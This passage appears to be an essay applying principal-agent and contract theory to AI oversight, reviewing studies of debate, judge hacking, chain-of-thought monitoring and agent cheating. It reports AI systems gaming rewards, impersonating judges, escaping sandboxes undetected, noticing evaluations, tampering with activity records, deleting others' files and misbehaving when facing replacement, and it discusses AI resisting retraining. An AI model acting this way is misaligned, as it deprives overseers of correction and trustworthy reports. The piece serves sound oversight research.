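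Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims in three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent among people who read a debate and fell from 51 to 49 per cent among those who questioned a consultant.

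This result is encouraging, but weaker than it looks. The people who read debates started 9 points below 50 per cent, so tossing a coin instead would have improved their accuracy by that much. The groups seem, from the percentages, to have had 92 and 80 people, few enough that the difference between 58 and 49 per cent could be chance. A larger pool that included people who read a debate before discussing it in a group was right 61 per cent of the time. This is better evidence that debate works better than guessing.

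Combining judges seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Confidence also helped predict accuracy. Judges who were at least 85 per cent sure were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judges were that sure.

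### Experiments with AI models as judges

AI models did worse as judges in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, though that drop could be due to chance. The three least capable judges, all small open models, became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72 per cent to 47.5. So a judge who knows less doesn't necessarily gain more from a debate.

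*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution and defended it to the weaker one, which judged it. In the debate version, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

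In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. The pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule.

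An adversarial format may not suit even the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of debating. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. But a judge who relies on agreement between two agents is vulnerable if they share an aim she doesn't, as the headteacher was with her two IT managers.

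### Training against a judge

The models in these experiments were not trained against the judge. Such training is a harder test, because it rewards a model for anything that persuades the judge.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models to solve school maths problems, with another model as the only judge and no critic. In one case the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while the share that were right fell from 33 to 25 per cent. Across 12 pairs of trained model and judge, accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The judge was at least as large as the trained model in 11 of the pairs, so an agent doesn't have to be more capable than its judge to get wrong answers accepted. One judge accepted a fluent solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

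In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic.

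With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as it was at the start for much longer, and the model kept its best accuracy of 74.7 per cent. The best accuracy was 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. Slower training could be part of why the gains lasted, since the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, but it wouldn't readily explain the higher peak. When they weakened the judge further by allowing it no hidden reasoning and fewer than 50 words, one critique was not enough, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for most of the loss.

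The critic learned to manipulate the judge too. In early trials it won nearly every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited how many words it could use. It made up quotations when facing the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them. They also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was on, but it learned slowly.

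A smaller study suggests that the solver can improve even while the judge gets worse. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a critic learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and wrong in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. A solver can still gain from being right if the judge rejects wrong solutions even more often. This result comes from a single training run for each method, and it would do little to help a principal who needed to know which solutions to use.

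### When there is no last step to check

Every method so far ends with a question the principal can answer. The hospital manager checks a rota, and the judge in the programming debate looks up a version number. But nobody can check in this way whether a school's new curriculum will make its pupils wiser, or whether a research plan is good.

A principal who cannot check an answer could use her own opinion of it instead. Suppose she pays an adviser by the scoring rule, with x equal to 1 if she ends up liking his plan. He then does best to report the true probability that she will like it. If she likes 80 per cent of bad plans that are well written, he should report 0.8 for such a plan. The rule still rewards him for honesty, but about her opinion rather than the plan's quality.

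Debate has the same limitation, and a debater may be able to make it worse. Suppose the judge answers 1 per cent of small questions wrongly. If debates ended on questions chosen at random, she would misjudge about 1 per cent of debates. A dishonest debater who knows which questions she gets wrong will try to steer every debate towards one of them, and her error rate could be far higher. UK AISI counts such systematic human error among the main open problems for debate. It hopes to design debates that work without anyone knowing which questions the judge gets wrong, by detecting when errors on a small set of questions could reverse the result and reporting uncertainty in those cases.

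Stable arguments offer some protection against a judge's mistakes. If a conclusion rests on many separate judgements, scattered mistakes will not overturn it. But a judge who is too impressed by confident writing will make the same mistake in many of those judgements, just as one flawed method could spoil every study of a drug.

A critic can still be useful on open questions if the principal can recognise a flaw once the critic points it out. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which critiques by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries, which have no single right answer, though the critics also invented some flaws. A homeowner who can't judge a plan for her roof may see the problem at once when a rival builder points out that water would run towards the chimney. But if she would need ten years' training to understand the flaw, she can't judge the rival's objection either.

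Experiments have not yet shown how far this goes. Carro, Elasky, Kenton and their colleagues all used questions with known answers, which they needed to measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to spot on subjective questions. Without known answers, developers would also have trouble noticing the failure, because they would see only the model's reward. In the maths experiments, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the researchers knew this only because they had the right answers.

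## How overseeing an AI system differs from hiring an agent

In the maths experiments, the reward was a score that a program gave each answer. The program then adjusted the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. Training of this kind changes the agent itself, and the change remains after the scoring stops, whereas a bonus gives a worker a reason to do something without changing what he wants.

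### Rewards that nobody has to pay

In the two-outcome example, work costs the agent 6, and the principal has to leave him a rent of 3 to get it done. If the agent is instead a model in training, for which work has no cost, any reward for passing will favour real work, and the rent formula gives zero. But the principal can no longer fix problems by raising the reward. If a fake passes 91 per cent of the time, training favours the fake, and a larger reward only strengthens the effect.

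Developers usually penalise a model for straying too far from how it behaved before, which helps keep its language fluent. The penalty works somewhat like a cost of effort. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the developer uses those values as the rewards, the odds of a neutral reply rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The model is then neutral 23 per cent of the time, and the user gets an average value of 1.23.

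The developer does better by exaggerating the user's preferences when setting rewards. Rewards of 0 and 3 multiply the odds of a neutral reply by about 20, so the model is neutral 69 per cent of the time and the user gets 1.69 on average. Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards must stay within a fixed range, the best scheme gives the maximum to every reply the user values above some threshold and the minimum to every reply below it.

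An employer who triples a bonus has to pay it, but a developer can triple a model's reward without spending more. The main reason to limit rewards is that very large ones encourage reward hacking, in which a model scores well with poor answers. Exaggerating rewards also works only if the developer has ranked the replies correctly. If she had ranked these two replies in the wrong order, the same rewards would have made the model left-leaning more than 99 per cent of the time.

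### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behavior, to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because people can't think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts couldn't verify some terms. The first two reasons also apply to reward functions, which have further gaps because nobody yet knows how to teach a machine certain goals. Contract drafters and AI designers may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to fill them once they know more. So a flawed reward function doesn't always mean the designer was careless.

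Law and custom usually fill the gaps in contracts between people. A gardener paid by the metre of hedge knows without being told not to trim the neighbour's. A reward function that counts metres trimmed gives an AI system no reason to stop at the boundary. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can fill gaps as people do. Language models have since learned a great deal about human customs from what people write, so the harder problem now is probably getting them to follow a custom when breaking it earns more reward.

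Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI system weakly strategic if its reward differs from what people want, so that it can earn a high reward at their expense. A strongly strategic system would also act to protect its reward function, for example by manipulating people or resisting shutdown. For weakly strategic systems, they recommend following Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice about builders and teachers, which is to keep rewards for measurable results weak if strong ones would lead the agent to neglect everything else.

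Proposals for strongly strategic systems are more tentative. One idea is to learn about a system's aims from how willingly it asks for human input. Suppose a well-aligned system loses 1 unit of utility when a person intervenes, because the two would mostly have agreed anyway, and a badly aligned system loses 5. A reward of 3 units for asking would then lead only the well-aligned system to ask. This wouldn't work if the badly aligned system could choose to ask only about decisions it didn't mind a person changing.

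### Enforcing the terms

All the contract theory so far relies on someone to enforce the contract. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong objected to Hanson that institutions might be too weak to enforce one against a powerful AI system. A reader added that societies have had a long time to develop institutions that restrain human agents, and might not have as long with AI.

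One reply is that people will mostly delegate to AI systems by training them, not by signing legal contracts with them. If training gives a system the right aims, it will pursue them without a court forcing it to. It will even have a reason to stop anyone from changing those aims.

A system that protects its aims is useful if those aims are right, but it would protect mistaken aims just as firmly. Suppose a warehouse trains a robot to move as many parcels as possible, and the manager later finds that it breaks too many. A gentler routine would move 80 parcels an hour instead of 100. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a worker with a contract could demand compensation for such a change, and suggest that a strongly strategic AI might also need to be "bought out". If the robot judged the new routine by its old reward, it would require compensation worth 20 parcels an hour. It might also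 hide the breakages so that the manager never thought of changing the reward.

A manager who can retrain the robot without its agreement doesn't have to offer it anything in return for changing its aims. Self-enforcing aims are therefore much less dangerous while she keeps that power, but she will need the power most if the robot is capable enough to take it away.

### Refusal and punishment

An AI system usually can't decline a job. In the two-outcome model, though, taking away the agent's right to refuse would not lower his wage, because the wage that makes him work already makes the job better for him than declining.

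A principal can easily punish an AI system during training. Under the method Wang and colleagues describe, only the differences between rewards matter, so giving 10 for a pass and 0 for a fail has the same effect as giving 0 for a pass and −10 for a fail. Limited liability, which cost the principal a rent of 3 when the agent was human, doesn't apply.

Once an AI system is at work, the principal can shut it down or retrain it, but this threat deters the system only if it wants to avoid being shut down or changed. If it wants something it could earn, such as computing time, she could reward it much as she would a person. Employers use the threat of dismissal to discourage misconduct, but a similar threat seems to have prompted misconduct in some AI models. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites simulated tests in which models from several developers misbehaved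 when their goals conflicted with their instructions or when they learned that they faced replacement.

Overseers have so far responded to misconduct mainly by limiting what agents can do. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, well outside their task. An employer whose staff had done the same thing would probably have started by dismissing someone. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI instead paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them.

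### Copies of one model

An employer can make workers compete. Suppose she promises 20 to whichever of two workers does the better job, and work costs each of them 6. If only one works, he wins 90 per cent of the time. If both work or neither does, each has an even chance. Whatever the other does, working raises a worker's chance of winning by 40 percentage points. That is worth 8 to him, more than the 6 it costs him to work, so both work.

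Two copies of one AI model might have the same goal and not care which of them wins the contest. Together they would get 20 if neither worked and only 8 after costs if both did, so the contest would give them no reason to work. They wouldn't need to discuss this, because each could predict what the other would do.

Competition between copies of an AI system may still work during training, because the scoring program reinforces the better of two answers regardless of the copies' goals. But if both copies give equally bad answers, there is no better one to reinforce.

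### What the principal can do to an AI agent

The overseer of an AI system also has powers that no employer has. She can run the agent on the same job many times from the same starting point. If it breaks a rule in 1 per cent of runs, she has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation in 300 runs. She can also examine the model's internal workings, or change what it believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

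The principal can also retrain an AI system to be easier to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about what it then produces. It improved all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so it avoids directly rewarding a model for getting past one. But the researchers had set up these three models as test cases, so the results are weaker evidence about a capable model that has become hard to read during ordinary development.

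Rerunning a job is also less informative if the agent can recognise a test. An agent could behave perfectly in all 300 runs if it broke the rule only when it was confident that nobody was testing it.

### Deciding when to delegate

Dessein showed when a principal should hand over a decision if she knows exactly how far the agent's aims differ from hers. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider a principal who is uncertain about the agent's aims, the accuracy of his beliefs and which decisions he will face. They call this last factor reach, because a more capable agent can access opportunities that she can't.

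In one of their examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the principal can open it or leave it shut. On her own, she would open it and get 2 on average. The agent can first learn one of the two amounts the box does not hold. If he shared her aims, he would leave the box shut after ruling out the 8, and her average would rise to 2.33. But he values opening it either 4 more than she does or 3 less, and she doesn't know which. If he values it more, he opens the box whatever he learns, and if he values it less, he leaves it shut too often. Her average when he decides is about 1.92, so she does slightly better by deciding for herself.

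In another example, the agent has the same beliefs and aims as the principal but greater reach, meaning that he can find boxes she can't. She is equally likely to face any of three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the last one shut, so she gets 0.67 on average. The agent can also find two better boxes, worth 2.5 and 5. If he is equally likely to face any of the five and passes on all the proceeds, she gets 1.90 on average. She would therefore gain from delegating even if he kept up to 1.23 each time.

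The agent's greater reach can also hurt the principal, as Herrmann and colleagues note. Suppose the agent might face a sixth box that he wants to open for his own reasons, though opening it lowers her payoff by 10. Her average payoff then falls to −0.08, which is worse than she would have done with her own three boxes.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if, on learning what he believed and wanted, she would agree with his preference between any two options. Otherwise, some possible decision would offer just two options they disagreed about, and he would pick the one she thought worse. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less agreement, and can be sensible even when the agent's aims differ noticeably from hers.

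This advice is useful for a principal who can estimate which decisions the agent will face. A principal who is much less capable than the agent may not know that the sixth box exists. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn whether delegation benefits her by trying it repeatedly, but they add that this works less well as the stakes rise. She could instead restrict the agent to decisions she understands, but she would then give up the better boxes.

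### What monitors can still see

Overseers need a way to notice when an agent misbehaves. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that let AISI's monitors catch misbehaviour in new models and found that many are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

One such property is that models have needed to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. No model AISI had previously tested got beyond problems of about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts the figure at roughly 15 to 40 minutes on a wider range of tasks. Earlier that year, the same researchers' median forecast was that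 models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

AISI found that recent models are better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models given this instruction, so the result doesn't show how often models do this unprompted.

AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The rate was 32 per cent for a newer model from a developer AISI did not name.

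These figures leave out the runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The audit models help show why the increase matters. Suppose an agent gains 10 from an unnoticed escape and suffers a penalty whenever an attempt fails or the monitor catches it. At a success rate of 15 per cent, a penalty of 1.8 would deter it, but at 45 per cent the penalty would have to be 8.2. A penalty that large would be easy to arrange for a well-paid employee, but it is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI system.

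A separate OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), helps explain the trend. It finds that as models get better at predicting text, which is the main thing developers first train them to do, they get better at reasoning without writing anything down. Some changes to their internal design also improve this unwritten reasoning. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, can give them more control over what their written reasoning shows. The researchers call their measurements imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

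If this is right, a model can become harder to oversee even if it isn't trying to hide anything. In the terms used for human agents, better reasoning also gives the agent more power over what the principal sees. An experienced accountant who does sums in his head leaves an auditor less to read than a novice who writes out every step, even if both are honest.

Models also detect that they are being watched. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. This is a serious problem for an overseer who hopes to learn about an agent by rerunning it.

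Monitoring can still reveal misconduct. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, and that their written reasoning made this plain. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. But it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. When GPT-6 Astra came out, The Stack quoted OpenAI's Tomek Korbak as saying that reading a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now".

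### How often agents cheat

An AI agent that could get away with misconduct won't necessarily attempt it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should have respected. It gives each model's average over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) describes one of these scenarios in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of files, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Most people would know not to delete a file that others were using.

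| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in a ranking of models by how little they cheated, while several open models were among the worst. The two models that cheated least are also among the most capable. This supports Hanson's suspicion that smarter agents need not be worse, and suggests that how developers train a model matters more than how capable it is.

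But Gray Swan can count only the cheating it detects, and a model that recognised the tests or hid its cheating well would also get a low score. Even a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean 8,000 violations in a million jobs of this kind.

Agents may also cheat more on harder tasks. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (July 2026) reports on AISI's tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. An overseer who asks an agent whether it cheated is relying on cheap talk, and these models had little incentive to admit it.

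### AI systems that supervise other AI systems

No person could read everything that thousands of agents do, so overseers increasingly rely on intermediaries. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that one leading AI model typically reviews another's actions and reasoning.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* uses contract theory to analyse multi-agent systems. In its basic case, a supervising AI splits a job among several specialised agents and combines their results. The agents have private information because each has read material that the supervisor hasn't, and the supervisor sees little or none of the reasoning behind their answers. If their goals also differ from the supervisor's, the result can fall short of the supervisor's goals, and the paper calls this shortfall agency loss.

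The paper separates two problems that need different remedies. If an agent hides what it does, the supervisor needs better monitoring or rewards based on results. If it hides what kind of agent it is, the supervisor needs to test it beforehand in ways that can tell real alignment from a good imitation. The distinction is helpful, but the paper's main example is a gold miner who works hard because his employer pays a bonus for finding gold. The paper's remedies need some equivalent of that bonus, and it is not obvious what a supervising model could offer another model during a job.

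The supervisor in these systems may be no more capable than the agents, or may be another copy of the same model. In that case, a person who relies on the supervisor has two agents she can't judge instead of one.

### Outside auditors

The public relies on developers to oversee their AI systems, which adds a second principal-agent relationship. Developers have their own interests and know far more about their systems than anyone outside. Most public information about the safety of AI models comes from developers' own tests, as InternetUA notes.

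A developer can hire an outside auditor to check its safety claims, but the auditor is another agent and relies on the developer for its fees. Suppose an auditor expects to earn £5 million in future fees from a developer that would drop it after a critical report. If somebody exposed a false clean report, the auditor would lose £50 million of business elsewhere. It has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. That chance could be much lower if the evidence is on the developer's computers. If a public body chose the auditors and paid them from a levy on the companies, an auditor would no longer risk losing the client over a critical report.

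monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose placing independent evaluators inside the developer. They observe that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main check on the agents it uses internally. The evaluators would test specific claims about these monitors, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

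Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. An evaluator with full access could use the developer's records to check that monitors cover every place where the developer uses its agents internally, even if the evaluator were far less capable than the agents. It is harder to check that the monitors would notice if an agent started operating outside the developer's control. The evaluator could stage such incidents and count how many the monitors caught, but like the shop owner who planted diluted oil, it could stage only the kinds it had thought of. To establish that the monitors themselves are trustworthy, the evaluator has to judge an AI system that may be more capable than it is.
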